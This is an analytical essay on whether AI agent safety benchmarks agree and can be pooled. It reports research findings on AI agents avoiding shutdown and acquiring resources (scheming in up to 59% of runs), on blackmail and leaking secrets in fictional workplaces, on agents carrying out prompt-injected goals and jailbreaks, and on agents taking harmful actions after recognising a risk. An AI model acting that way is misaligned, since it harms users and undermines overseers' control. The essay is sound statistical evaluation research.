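Grok 4.20 is the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest failure rate on ODCV-Bench but is tied for the highest on AgentDojo. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely helped with harmful requests but broke constraints in 45% of its ODCV-Bench runs. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the worst model on InjecAgent but the second best on ODCV-Bench.

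Li and colleagues measured agreement between the four rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. They left out Llama 4 Maverick because it has no AgentHarm score. For the other 11 models, they found W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) and concluded that the rankings agree no more than random ones would.

### How Kendall's W works

To calculate W, an analyst ranks the models on each benchmark, gives tied models the average of the ranks they share, and adds up each model's ranks. With four benchmarks in perfect agreement about 11 models, the totals would be 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 44. With unrelated benchmarks, the totals would cluster around their mean of 24. If S is the sum of the squared distances of the totals from that mean, then for m benchmarks and n models:

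W = S / S_max, where S_max = m²(n³ − n) / 12

W also has a simple relation to the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks. Without ties, it is:

mean rank correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Unrelated rankings have a mean correlation of zero, so the expected W for four benchmarks is 0.25. A W of 0.10 implies a mean correlation of −0.20, which is close to the minimum of −0.33, reached when W = 0. The minimum is above −1 because four rankings cannot all be opposites of one another.

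The p-value of 0.94 also means that the benchmarks disagree more than most random rankings do. Unrelated rankings would produce a W of 0.10 or more 94% of the time, and a lower one only about 6% of the time. The disagreement could be chance, some benchmarks could reward behaviour that others penalise, or one column could be ranked in the wrong direction.

Recalculating W from the published scores gives 0.19 (p is about 0.67) rather than the reported 0.10. The rank totals run from 17 for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 34 for Grok 4.20, and S is 267. S_max is 1,404 after the standard correction for ties, or 1,760 without it. Rounding in the published table could lower W only to about 0.16, so Li and colleagues probably handled ties differently. The recalculated W is still below 0.25 and gives no sign of agreement.

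Many of the ties come from InjecAgent, where 10 of the 11 models scored zero. The other model, Grok 4.20, carried out one of 50 attacks. Li and colleagues had already switched to the more forceful attack because the basic one gave rates near zero for most models. InjecAgent's contribution to W therefore depends on one response from one model, which gives little evidence of whether its ranking agrees with those of the other benchmarks. AgentHarm also separates many of the models poorly. For example, GPT-5.4's 4% and Minimax M2.7's 12% are two and six tasks out of 50, and their confidence intervals overlap.

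### Which direction the AgentDojo scores run

Li and colleagues calculate their AgentDojo figures as one minus a security score. This gives unsafe rates only if the score is the share of attacks that failed. If it is the share that succeeded, the figures are safe rates, and the three models at 100% are the safest.

It is unclear from the documentation whether a positive security result in AgentDojo means the attack succeeded or failed. In the original paper, Debenedetti and colleagues describe a security function that checks whether the attacker's goal has been met, so a positive result means a successful attack. Li and colleagues used a version of AgentDojo written for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The Inspect documentation defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but labels it "targeted attack success rate".

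Results from other tests offer indirect evidence. The Inspect documentation lists attack success rates of 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% for GPT-4o, both with the software's default attack. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) reports rates between 0% and 2.2% for six newer models on AgentDojo with a fixed attacker goal. In *AutoDojo* (2026), the standard attack succeeds less than 10% of the time against an undefended DeepSeek-v4-Pro. *IterInject* (2026) reports 16.1% for a MiniMax model with AgentDojo's own attack prompts. Its stronger, optimised attack reached only 17.5% on a GLM model.

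Two other sources cover the same models as Li and colleagues. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes legal tasks with planted instructions, and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives xAI's own AgentDojo result.

| Model | AgentDojo as published | Reversed | Closest result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 0% | 9.5–12.5% on legal tasks (*DTap*) |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 0% | 58–59% on legal tasks (*DTap*) |
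| Minimax M2.7 | 89% | 11% | 16.1% for a MiniMax model (*IterInject*) |
| GLM-5.1 | 97% | 3% | 0.7% for GLM-5.3 (*On Task, Off Track*) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97% | 3% | 1.5% for Kimi K3 (*On Task, Off Track*) |
| Grok 4.20 | 40% | 60% | 33% (xAI) |

Four of the six results are much closer to the reversed figures. GPT-5.4's result is slightly closer to the published figure, though it comes from a different test. Grok 4.20's result is the best evidence that the published direction is correct, because it comes from the same model on the same benchmark. But the two teams' set-ups evidently differ, since xAI reports a violation rate of 30% on AgentHarm and Li and colleagues found 74%. A rate of 33% would also make Grok 4.20 one of the more vulnerable models on AgentDojo, where most others are below 20%, and this matches its position in the reversed column.

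InjecAgent also tests planted instructions, so it can serve as a check on the AgentDojo results. The models at 100% on AgentDojo carried out none of InjecAgent's 50 attacks, which is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' view that these models follow every instruction they read. Llama 4 Maverick's results fit that view better, since it failed 42% of the time on InjecAgent and would have a rate of only 8% on AgentDojo if the column were reversed.

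A rate of 100% would also require a very capable agent, because it would have to complete every attacker's goal it met, and some of AgentDojo's goals take many steps. An agent can score 0% just by ignoring planted text. Even with no attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed only 83% of ordinary user tasks in the Inspect version.

Li and colleagues defend the figures by noting that the models rank consistently across four of the workspaces, with rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.92. This check cannot detect a reversal, because the workspaces would agree just as well if they all had the wrong sign.

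Most of this evidence favours a reversal, but confirming one would take the scorer's code or the full run logs, which Li and colleagues withheld because of their size. Until someone checks, it makes sense to calculate the agreement both with and without the reversal.

### What reversing the column does to W

Reversing AgentDojo raises W from 0.19 to 0.56. The p-values below come from the usual chi-squared approximation, which is rough for so few benchmarks.

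| Data | Expected W if unrelated | W as published | W with AgentDojo reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four benchmarks, 11 models | 0.25 | 0.19 (p = 0.67) | 0.56 (p = 0.01) |
| Without InjecAgent, 11 models | 0.33 | 0.19 (p = 0.84) | 0.61 (p = 0.05) |
| Without InjecAgent and Grok 4.20, 10 models | 0.33 | 0.22 (p = 0.75) | 0.48 (p = 0.17) |

The claim that agent safety rankings are no better than random therefore depends on the direction of the AgentDojo column. Reversing that column removes two of the four conflicts described earlier. Grok 4.20 then ranks as the least safe of the 11 models on every benchmark, and Claude Opus 4.6 ranks among the safest on all of them. The conflicts for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick remain.

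Much of the new agreement comes from Grok 4.20. Without it, W is 0.48 and could easily be due to chance. AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench, whose scores do not depend on the AgentDojo question, have a rank correlation of 0.30 across the 11 models and 0.06 without Grok 4.20. A pooled score could identify one model that is unsafe in several ways but provide little information about how the other ten rank.

### A larger panel of older models

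Wang and colleagues tested 22 models from 2024 and 2025, made by nine developers, and ran each benchmark with its official code and scorer. Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, but only five have AgentDojo results, too few for a useful comparison with InjecAgent.

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of only +0.02 between not completing harmful tasks on AgentHarm and recognising harmless records on R-Judge. In their first seven models the correlation was −0.64. That seemed to show a trade-off, which could plausibly be explained by cautious models mistaking harmless records for harmful ones. But when they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other.

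Even the result from 18 models is fragile. Leaving out one developer at a time gives values from −0.22 to +0.39, because models from the same developer tend to resemble one another. Li and colleagues' 11 models have the same problem. With only 11 models, chance alone produces rank correlations as large as 0.6 between unrelated scores in about one case in twenty.

Wang and colleagues give the median correlation between benchmarks as 0.22. This figure seems to ignore the direction of each correlation. Their published scores for the 18 models give these values:

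| Pair | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent | +0.39 |
| R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm | +0.02 |
| InjecAgent and AgentHarm | −0.22 |

With their signs kept, the rank correlations have a median of 0.02 and a mean of 0.06. This mean is equivalent to a Kendall's W of 0.37, whereas unrelated rankings would give 0.33. The median is 0.22 only if the minus sign is dropped.

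The three benchmarks disagree because they measure different things, not because their individual scores are noisy. Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves and compared how the halves ranked the models. The two halves of AgentHarm correlated at 0.93, which implies a reliability of 0.96 for the full set. The figures for InjecAgent and R-Judge specificity were 0.98 and 0.99.

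### Tests of the same behaviour

Wang and colleagues wrapped 50 forbidden prompts from StrongREJECT, a test of harmful compliance, in three published jailbreaks. They also measured how often each model avoided blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional workplace scenarios, and how often it completed customer-service tasks in τ²-bench. These three benchmarks test different behaviours, so low correlations between them are not evidence against any of them. Comparing a benchmark with another test of the same behaviour is more informative.

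They then removed the influence of general knowledge, which they measured with two exams, MMLU and GPQA. They ranked the models on each test, subtracted the part of each ranking that the exam results predicted, and correlated what was left.

| Safety benchmark | Resisting jailbreaks | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Completing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | +0.72 | +0.13 | −0.23 |
| InjecAgent | +0.21 | +0.28 | +0.16 |
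| R-Judge specificity | −0.11 | +0.37 | −0.09 |

Results on AgentHarm and the jailbreak test agree well, even though the model has tools in the first and only answers questions in the second. This is good convergent evidence that refusing harmful requests is a stable property of a model. AgentHarm results are less closely related to rates of blackmail and leaking, which suggests that the property does not extend to misconduct that no user has asked for.

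The 95% interval for the 0.72 runs from 0.17 to 0.97 when Wang and colleagues resample whole developers instead of single models. Two models with jailbreak results had no usable AgentHarm score, and some assumptions about their missing scores extend the interval below zero. OpenAI models graded both tests, which could explain part of the correlation. A general tendency to refuse is a less likely explanation, because AgentHarm scores had almost no correlation (−0.01) with refusals of harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

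None of the other eight correlations is distinguishable from zero, but the study could easily have missed real ones. With 18 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of about 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. Safety scores may therefore still be related to an agent's usefulness beyond what general knowledge explains, but any such link in the last column was too weak to detect with this panel.

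"Prompt injection" may be too broad a category for tests of planted instructions. *On Task, Off Track* changed the attacker's goal to one close to the user's own task but with an incorrect result, which raised success rates on AgentDojo from at most 2.2% to between 3.4% and 16.4%. In the paper's language tasks, Claude Opus 5 was the hardest model to steer towards a harmful result, at 4.1%, but it produced an incorrect result 19.2% of the time, twice the rate of Gemini 3.7 Flash.

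### What weak correlations imply for a composite

Supporters of pooling can reply that weak correlations are enough if there are many benchmarks. School exams work this way, since answers to any two questions are only loosely related but the total mark is dependable. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists have used since 1910, gives the reliability of an average of k tests with a mean correlation of r:

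reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If each test has a variance of 1, the sum of k tests has a variance of k + k(k − 1)r, of which k²r comes from what the tests share. Dividing this shared variance by the total gives the formula. The formula also links the two AgentHarm figures above, since doubling the length of a test whose halves correlate at 0.93 gives a reliability of 2 × 0.93 / 1.93, or 0.96. Reliability here means the expected correlation between two composites, each built from k different benchmarks of the same general kind.

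| Mean correlation between benchmarks | Where it comes from | 4 benchmarks | 40 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | Wang and colleagues' median, signs ignored | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.06 | The same three correlations, signs kept | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.41 | Li and colleagues' data, AgentDojo reversed, InjecAgent left out | 0.74 | 0.97 |

At a correlation of 0.22, an average of four benchmarks would be a poor guide to how the same models would do on four others, but an average of 40 would be an excellent one. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take 32 benchmarks at a correlation of 0.22 and about 140 at 0.06. If two benchmarks rank models in opposite orders, averaging them cancels both rankings. In Li and colleagues' data, the mean correlation is negative when the AgentDojo column is used as published, so the reliability formula gives no meaningful answer.

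This calculation, like the generalizability analysis of ability benchmarks, treats the benchmarks as interchangeable draws from one population. If the 40 benchmarks fell into clusters, their composite score would mostly reflect the largest cluster.

### Capability as the shared part

A reliable composite measures whatever its benchmarks share, which may not be safety. Suppose 40 benchmarks each correlate at 0.47 with general capability and have nothing else in common. Any two of them would then correlate at 0.47², or 0.22. The average of all 40 would have a reliability of 0.92 and correlate at 0.96 with capability. A buyer would see a stable safety ranking that almost entirely reflected the models' general capability.

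*Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, is the standard reference for the problem that, in Wang and colleagues' summary, apparent progress in safety can be entangled with progress in general capability. In Wang and colleagues' own data, the entanglement depends on the metric. R-Judge's balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU at 0.71 and its headline F1 score at 0.76, but its specificity correlates at only 0.16. An analyst could therefore add or remove most of the capability signal by changing how R-Judge is scored.

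Wang and colleagues also looked for the strongest common pattern in the three benchmarks and two exams. In that pattern, scores on R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent and both exams rose together, while AgentHarm scores fell. If the pattern is real, the benchmarks mainly share something closer to capability than to refusing harm. But a standard test could not distinguish any common factor from chance, and when Meta's models were removed, AgentHarm scores rose with the others.

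Capability can also make a model look less safe. Across the ten models tested by Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), the rank correlation between completing ordinary tasks and falling for prompt injection attacks is 0.79. Command R+ completed 25% of ordinary tasks and carried out 1% of the attacks, while GPT-4o completed 69% and carried out 48%. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weak models often fail to do what the attacker wants even when the injection works. A composite of this benchmark and R-Judge would therefore penalise capability on this benchmark and reward it on R-Judge.

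The relationship between capability and safety may have changed with newer models. In a large public contest described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 8.5% of attempts succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2, although both models score about 85% on GPQA's hardest questions. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, at 0.5%. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for blackmail and leaking. More knowledgeable models behaved worse in their original panel of 21, with a correlation of −0.44, but the correlation was +0.07 among 19 models added later.

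Developers' choices may also explain the shared part. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found that a model's developer accounted for roughly a third of the variation in blackmail and leaking, and more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. A company that trains its models carefully against one risk may do the same for others. That would produce a real common factor in safety, which buyers would have good reason to measure. But this factor would depend on the developer as much as the model, and could disappear if the company changed its priorities. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives AgentDojo attack success rates of 5% and 1% for the model's two modes, and the company's next card gives 33% for Grok 4.20.

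If the AgentDojo column in Li and colleagues' data is reversed, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are among the safest models on all four benchmarks. Both are highly capable, and both come from developers that invest heavily in safety training. Either capability or safety training could explain their scores, and 11 models are too few to separate the two effects.

### A study that could settle the question

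The two existing studies cannot be merged, because none of Li and colleagues' models is among the 18 that Wang and colleagues compared. A better study would run one large set of models on at least two or three benchmarks for each kind of risk, and the benchmarks for the same risk would use different scorers. For example, it could use three benchmarks each for harmful requests, planted instructions and rule-breaking under pressure.

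If there is a general safety property, all nine benchmarks should be positively correlated after adjusting for capability. If there are three separate properties, the correlations should be high within each group of three and near zero between groups. If scores depend more on the scoring method than on the risk being tested, benchmarks scored by an LLM judge should correlate with each other regardless of what they test. The adjustment for capability should use agents' success at ordinary tasks as well as exam scores, since MMLU and GPQA do not test planning or tool use.

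The main obstacle is the number of models needed. It takes about 47 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, and about 160 for a correlation of 0.22. These figures assume independent models, so a panel with many versions from a few developers would have to be larger. Stanford AIMS has already collected results for 29 agents on 1,081 AgentDojo items, covering about three quarters of the agent-item combinations. New runs can also be cheap. Debenedetti and colleagues put the cost of running all 629 attack cases on GPT-4o at about $35 in 2024.

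The benchmarks would also have to be hard enough to separate current models, or most models would tie at zero as they did on InjecAgent. Repeating the attacks is one way to make a benchmark harder. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100.

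## How far test conditions explain the differences

If two benchmarks disagreed only because one allowed more attempts at each attack, an analyst could convert one result to match the other before pooling them. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, a conversion that treats attempts as independent is roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100. The success rate for one attempt was 4.7%, which converts to 1 − 0.953¹⁰, or 38%, for ten attempts and to 99% for 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The conversion is probably too high at 100 because in some cases every attempt fails.

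Supporters of pooling need conversions like this for the scaffold, the environment, the strength of the attack and the judge. If these test conditions cause most of the heterogeneity, an analyst can adjust all the results to the same conditions and pool them. If they cause little of it, adjustment would not help, because the disagreement comes from benchmarks measuring different constructs or from real differences in how the model behaves across situations.

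### Meta-regression

Meta-regression estimates how much of the heterogeneity a moderator explains. It adds the moderator, x, to the random-effects model:

yᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + uᵢ + eᵢ

Here yᵢ is the log odds of a safe run in test i. Suppose x is 1 for tests with an LLM judge and 0 for tests scored by code. Then β₀ is the mean log odds for code-scored tests, and β₁ is the difference an LLM judge makes. To adjust every result to code scoring, the analyst subtracts β₁ from the tests with an LLM judge. The terms u and e still stand for heterogeneity and sampling error, but u now covers only the heterogeneity that the moderator leaves unexplained. The share it explains is:

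R² = 1 − τ² with the moderator / τ² without it

For example, Model B's four safety rates from the Singapore–Korea study had a τ² of 1.37. If x is 1 for the Singapore scenarios and 0 for the Korean ones, β₁ is 4.05, which means the odds of a safe run were about 58 times as high on the Singapore scenarios (95% interval 11 to 300). The remaining τ² is zero, so R² is 100%. If x marks the pipeline instead, Cochran's Q falls only from 23.7 to 23.5 and R² is zero.

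There are only three ways to divide four results into two pairs, so a meaningless label would have had a one-in-three chance of producing the same 100%. The label "Singapore scenarios" also covers every difference between the two sets, including the kind of work, the wording and who wrote them, and the regression cannot show which of these matters. Deeks and colleagues generally advise against meta-regression with fewer than ten studies.

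### Features that always occur together

More benchmarks would help only if their features varied independently. Li and colleagues classified the four benchmarks in their comparison by six design features, but five of these features divide the benchmarks in only two ways. AgentDojo and InjecAgent share the same source of danger, scoring method and level at which the scorer judges behaviour, while AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench differ from them and from each other on all three. In type of environment and treatment of usefulness, AgentHarm matches InjecAgent and AgentDojo matches ODCV-Bench.

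A high unsafe rate on ODCV-Bench could therefore come from its LLM judges, its open-ended tools or the pressure to meet a target. No regression on these four benchmarks could separate the three explanations. A regression with the source of danger and the environment as moderators would have four coefficients for four results, so it would fit any results perfectly. Reclassifying AgentDojo as a sandbox, which its paper supports, would make the problem worse, because ODCV-Bench would then be the only benchmark with containers as well as the only one with LLM judges and open-ended tools.

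Some test conditions also coincide with the type of benchmark across the 40 benchmarks in the survey. All six dedicated memory benchmarks run in sandboxes, place the danger in the agent's environment and judge single actions. All nine multi-agent benchmarks run in sandboxes with a fixed set of tools. Only five of the 40 use containers or live systems, so any estimate of the effect of realism would depend on those five. Analysts would also have trouble getting the data they need, since 26 of the survey's 45 entries lack a basic detail such as the number of tasks or tools.

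### A meta-analysis of 126 coding agents

Research on coding agents has far more data. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, analysed 64,380 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real faults in Python software. The runs came from 126 configurations, each pairing a language model with one of 43 scaffolds, which the paper calls frameworks. Ma and colleagues treated each configuration as a study.

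They pooled a measure of how well a feature of a run, such as its number of turns, predicts success, rather than pooling success rates. Within each configuration, they compared every successful run with every failed one. The effect is the share of these pairs in which the successful run had the lower value, minus the share in which it had the higher value. An effect of +1 for turns would mean that every success took fewer turns than every failure. After they excluded configurations with too few successes or failures, 119 remained.

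The table shows five of the 13 features. An error cascade is a run of errors in quick succession, and the revisit rate measures how often an agent returns to a sequence of actions it has already tried.

| Feature | Mean effect | Configurations with positive / negative effect | I² | R², scaffold | R², model family |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of turns | +0.32 | 111 / 4 | 91% | 64% | 10% |
| Revisit rate | +0.26 | 113 / 3 | 90% | 51% | 20% |
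| Error cascades | +0.05 | 76 / 13 | 45% | 44% | 21% |
| Error rate | +0.01 | 47 / 48 | 69% | 36% | 26% |
| Share of actions that are tests | −0.04 | 29 / 55 | 76% | 34% | 32% |

For ten of the 13 features, I² was above 75%. The error rate is the clearest example of why a pooled mean can mislead. Its average effect is almost zero, but 47 configurations did better when they made fewer errors and 48 did better when they made more. Chance could also produce an even split if the true effect were zero everywhere, but then I² would be close to zero instead of 69%.

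Ma and colleagues describe their method as a DerSimonian–Laird random-effects analysis, but their formula for the mean weights each configuration by its sampling variance alone, as a fixed-effect analysis does. This affects the mean effects in the table but not I² or the counts of positive and negative effects.

The R² figures also need care, because a regression with 43 categories can fit a lot of random scatter. Ma and colleagues shuffled the scaffold labels 2,000 times and found that random labels explained 33% of the variance on average, and more than about 45% in one shuffle out of twenty. The 36% for error rate is therefore no better than chance. Seven of the 13 features passed this test, and the number of turns passed it easily.

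Even with this much data, the effects of scaffolds were hard to separate from those of models. Developers submit the combinations they expect to do well, so only 74 of 792 possible pairings of scaffold and model family appear in the data, and 36 scaffolds ran models from only one family. Ma and colleagues therefore also looked at three models that each appeared in six to eight scaffolds. With the model fixed, the scaffold explained a median of between 33% and 78% of the variation in the kinds of action the agents took. The scaffold changes how agents behave, but each one combines prompts, tools and limits, and the data cannot show which of these is responsible.

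Even an R² of 64% would shrink a prediction interval by at most about 40%. It would leave 36% of the variance in the true effects, and the square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so their standard deviation would still be 60% of its original size. These configurations were all tested on the same benchmark with the same scorer, whereas an analyst pooling safety benchmarks would have to adjust for differences in both, with far fewer studies.

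### Changing one condition at a time

Experiments that change a single condition while keeping the model and tasks fixed are more reliable than comparisons between existing results. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which reports tests by government institutes from several countries, includes an example. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, doubling one model's allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) barely changed its success rate, even though it had used up the original allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts. Someone with only the records of those attempts could reasonably have concluded that the limit caused the failures.

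Other experiments have found that test conditions have very large effects on safety. In *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, Hopman, Elstner and colleagues gave agents opportunities to scheme, for example by avoiding shutdown or acquiring resources. With ordinary prompts, almost none did. When the researchers added a passage to Gemini 3 Pro's prompt, it schemed in 59% of runs, but removing one file-editing tool cut the rate to 7%, according to Elstner's summary. Li and colleagues' survey reports 3% instead of 7%.

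*HarnessSafe* (2026) tests attacks that depend on content persisting in an agent's scaffold. It runs each case with the full attack and again with one element removed, keeping the permissions, time limits and number of stages the same. The full attack succeeded in 72 of 279 cases (25.8%). Removing any one element reduced this rate by at least 90%, and no attack succeeded without the trigger. The full attack succeeded in 24.7% of all 328 cases in the benchmark, which is close to 25.8% but is a different estimand. The paper warns against comparing the 24.7% figure with the results for the reduced attacks, because it includes 49 cases that did not qualify for all the versions.

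The table puts these results on a common scale with two others. The first is the effect of wording InjecAgent's attacks more forcefully. The second comes from the SafeAgents experiment, which Li and colleagues include in their survey. The experiment compared single agents with teams under a central coordinator on RedCode, a benchmark of risky coding tasks.

| Condition changed | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after | Change in the odds |
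|---|---|---|---|
| More forceful attack wording (InjecAgent, GPT-4) | 24% | 47% | 2.8 times higher |
| Coordinated team instead of one agent (RedCode) | 62.5% | 83.7% | 3.1 times higher |
| One tool removed (scheming, Gemini 3 Pro) | 59% | 7% | 19 times lower |
| One element of the attack removed (*HarnessSafe*) | 25.8% | At most 2.5% | At least 13 times lower |

These effects are large enough to explain much of the heterogeneity. The τ² of 1.37 for Model B corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.17 in log odds, or a factor of 3.2 in the odds. Changing only the wording of an attack shifts the odds by nearly that much.

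An analyst can use the effect of a test condition to adjust other results only if that effect is similar across models and settings. Hopman and colleagues found that the effects differed. Removing one tool almost stopped Gemini 3 Pro from scheming, yet removing all of its tools brought the rate back up to 63%. Gemini 3 Pro generally schemed more with tools, while Gemini Flash and Grok 4 schemed less, so a correction estimated from Gemini 3 Pro would move the other two models' results in the wrong direction. Closer oversight, which most people would expect to deter scheming, sometimes increased it.

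Testing several conditions together can reveal such interactions. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) varied 12 features of the environment, six of them strategic, and used Bayesian regression models to estimate the effect of each on unsanctioned behaviour. They also took steps to avoid circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose a hypothesis and test it. Trying every combination of 12 two-way conditions would take 4,096 versions of each scenario, so studies of this size need a statistical model to estimate effects from a smaller set. *SchemeArena* (2026) also switches several factors on and off. It uses the same language model to simulate the tools in every version, so a change of simulator cannot explain differences between versions.

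### Languages, judges and settings

In the main part of their exercise, Seah and colleagues tested two models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tasks involved fraud or leaks of sensitive information, and most came from existing benchmarks, including AgentHarm, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. Every task ran in the same simple scaffold with synthetic tools, and human annotators decided whether the agent had passed.

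The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with a mean of 46%. The smaller one passed between 14% and 35%, with a mean of 23%. If the larger model's true pass rate were the same in every language, nine results of this size would typically span about 12 percentage points by chance. The actual range was 24 points, so something connected with the language probably affected the results.

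The differences in pass rate between languages may come from the test conditions rather than the model's grasp of each language. Each institute annotated one to three languages, so the annotators changed along with the language. Translation errors also broke some of the tools, and the annotators counted an agent as failing a harmless task if it refused or could not use the tools. Even in English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore combines safety with competence, and a low rate in Telugu or Kiswahili could be due to a faulty translation.

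The comparison between the two models was more consistent across languages than their separate pass rates, since the larger model did better in all nine. Its lead was widest in English and smaller in Mandarin and French.

Two LLM judges scored the same runs. One disagreed with the human annotators on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the annotators. If the annotators were replaced with a judge that disagreed on 25% of tasks and always erred towards leniency, a pass rate of 46% would become 71%, a change as large as the whole range across languages.

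The LLM judges and human annotators sometimes disagreed about whether the task itself was harmful. In one case, the judges classified a request to move money from stolen accounts as harmless. In other cases, the agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question. The annotators counted this as a failure, but some judges counted it as a pass. The judge in the Singapore–Korea study agreed with people far more often, perhaps because it answered specific yes-or-no questions about each run. Correcting for "LLM judge" as a single moderator would treat these different judges as the same.

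Scores also depend on what the scorer sees. Liu, Guo and colleagues, in *Auditing Agent Harness Safety*, point out that most safety benchmarks check only the final output or the final state of the system. An agent could open files it had no permission to read, then return a harmless answer and pass. *REDAgentBench* (2026) documents agents stating that they recognise a risk and then taking the harmful action anyway. A judge that reads only the agent's reasoning might pass such a run, while one that also sees the tool calls would fail it.

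Ordinary settings such as temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, mattered less. South Korea's institute tested the larger model at 11 temperatures and found no significant difference in safety. In the exercise's cybersecurity tests, which measured the hacking ability of two other models, high temperatures made one model less successful but not the other. Seah and colleagues suggest that the second model's other sampling settings already limited its randomness.

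The cybersecurity teams also changed the agents' prompts and removed individual tools, but neither change had a significant effect. The choice of benchmark influenced success the most, and Cybench was much harder than the other benchmark, InterCode. This fits Model B's results, which depended on the scenarios and hardly at all on the pipeline.

Removing one tool almost stopped Gemini 3 Pro from scheming but made no clear difference to hacking ability, probably because the hacking agents' tools overlapped. An agent without its command-line tool could still do much of the same work in Python. No general correction for a missing tool could fit both cases.

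The conditions with the largest effects are also the hardest to treat as mere features of the test. An auditor might reasonably adjust for temperature, but a stronger attack or an extra tool changes the danger the agent faces or what it can do. If one benchmark uses weak attacks and another uses strong ones, adjusting both results to medium strength produces an estimate for an attack that neither benchmark tested.

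### Real tools and simulated tools

Li and colleagues argue that realistic environments reveal more unsafe behaviour than artificial ones. Their main evidence is a comparison between two benchmarks. OpenAgentSafety gives agents real tools inside containers, and agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of its vulnerable tasks even when the user's request was harmless. In ToolEmu, where a language model simulates the tools, the failure rate was 23.9%.

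ToolEmu's 23.9% is the rate for the safest agent it tested, so comparing it with a range for OpenAgentSafety is misleading. If the bottom of that range belongs to OpenAgentSafety's safest agent, a fairer comparison is 50% with 24%. That is still an odds ratio of 3.2, but the benchmarks differ in more than their environments. They also used different models and tasks, and OpenAgentSafety combined rules with an LLM judge. When people checked the failures that ToolEmu identified, they confirmed only 68.8% as realistic. The more forceful wording of InjecAgent's attacks changed the odds by a factor of 2.8, so a few such differences could produce a ratio of 3.2 even if the environment had no effect.

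The Singapore–Korea study is a better test of realism, though a small one. Only one of its two pipelines used live services, yet their safety rates barely differed. The pipelines also differed in other ways, and those differences could have cancelled out an effect of realism.

A direct test would run the same agents on the same tasks with both simulated and working tools. Seah and colleagues have already done some of the preparation. They wrote fixed synthetic tools for 25 of ToolEmu's tasks because a language model that simulates tools can give different replies each time. Adding a third version with real tools in a container would separate the effect of the simulation from the effect of realism. The test would need several models, since a correction estimated from one might not apply to the others.

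## How far each benchmark result can be trusted

Adjusting two results to the same scaffold and attack strength helps only if each result was accurate under its original conditions. This is often uncertain, because a scorer can reward the wrong behaviour, a developer may have trained the model on the test cases, and researchers may have dropped outputs that would have changed the score. Medical reviewers use risk-of-bias tools to look for similar problems, and AI researchers have written checklists that cover some of them.

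### How risk-of-bias tools work

*Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) describes RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomised trials. The tool covers five domains: how investigators assigned patients to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing outcome data, measurement of the outcome, and selection of the reported result. In each domain, reviewers answer signalling questions, such as whether the people who assessed the outcome knew which treatment each patient had received. The possible answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information".

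An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed judgement of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which reviewers can overrule if they explain why. The overall judgement is at least as severe as the one for the worst domain. Reviewers judge each result separately, because a trial may count deaths reliably but measure pain badly. They can also record the likely direction of the bias if they have a clear reason for predicting it.

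ROBINS-I is the equivalent tool for studies that did not assign treatments at random. In *Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study*, Sterne, Hernán and colleagues tell reviewers to start by describing a target trial, the hypothetical randomised trial that would answer the same question. *The application of ROBINS-I guidance in systematic reviews of non-randomised studies* lists the tool's seven domains, which include confounding and the selection of participants, and its four levels of risk, from low to critical. A revised version, *ROBINS-I V2*, adds algorithms that propose a judgement for each domain.

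Two further tools are for studies that more closely resemble benchmarks. Reviewers use QUADAS-2 for studies of diagnostic tests, to assess how researchers chose the patients, ran the test and established the true diagnosis. PROBAST is a similar tool for prediction models, and Takita and colleagues used it to rate the studies of AI diagnosis they reviewed. An LLM judge is in effect a diagnostic test for unsafe runs, so reviewers need to know how many unsafe runs it misses and how many safe runs it flags as unsafe.

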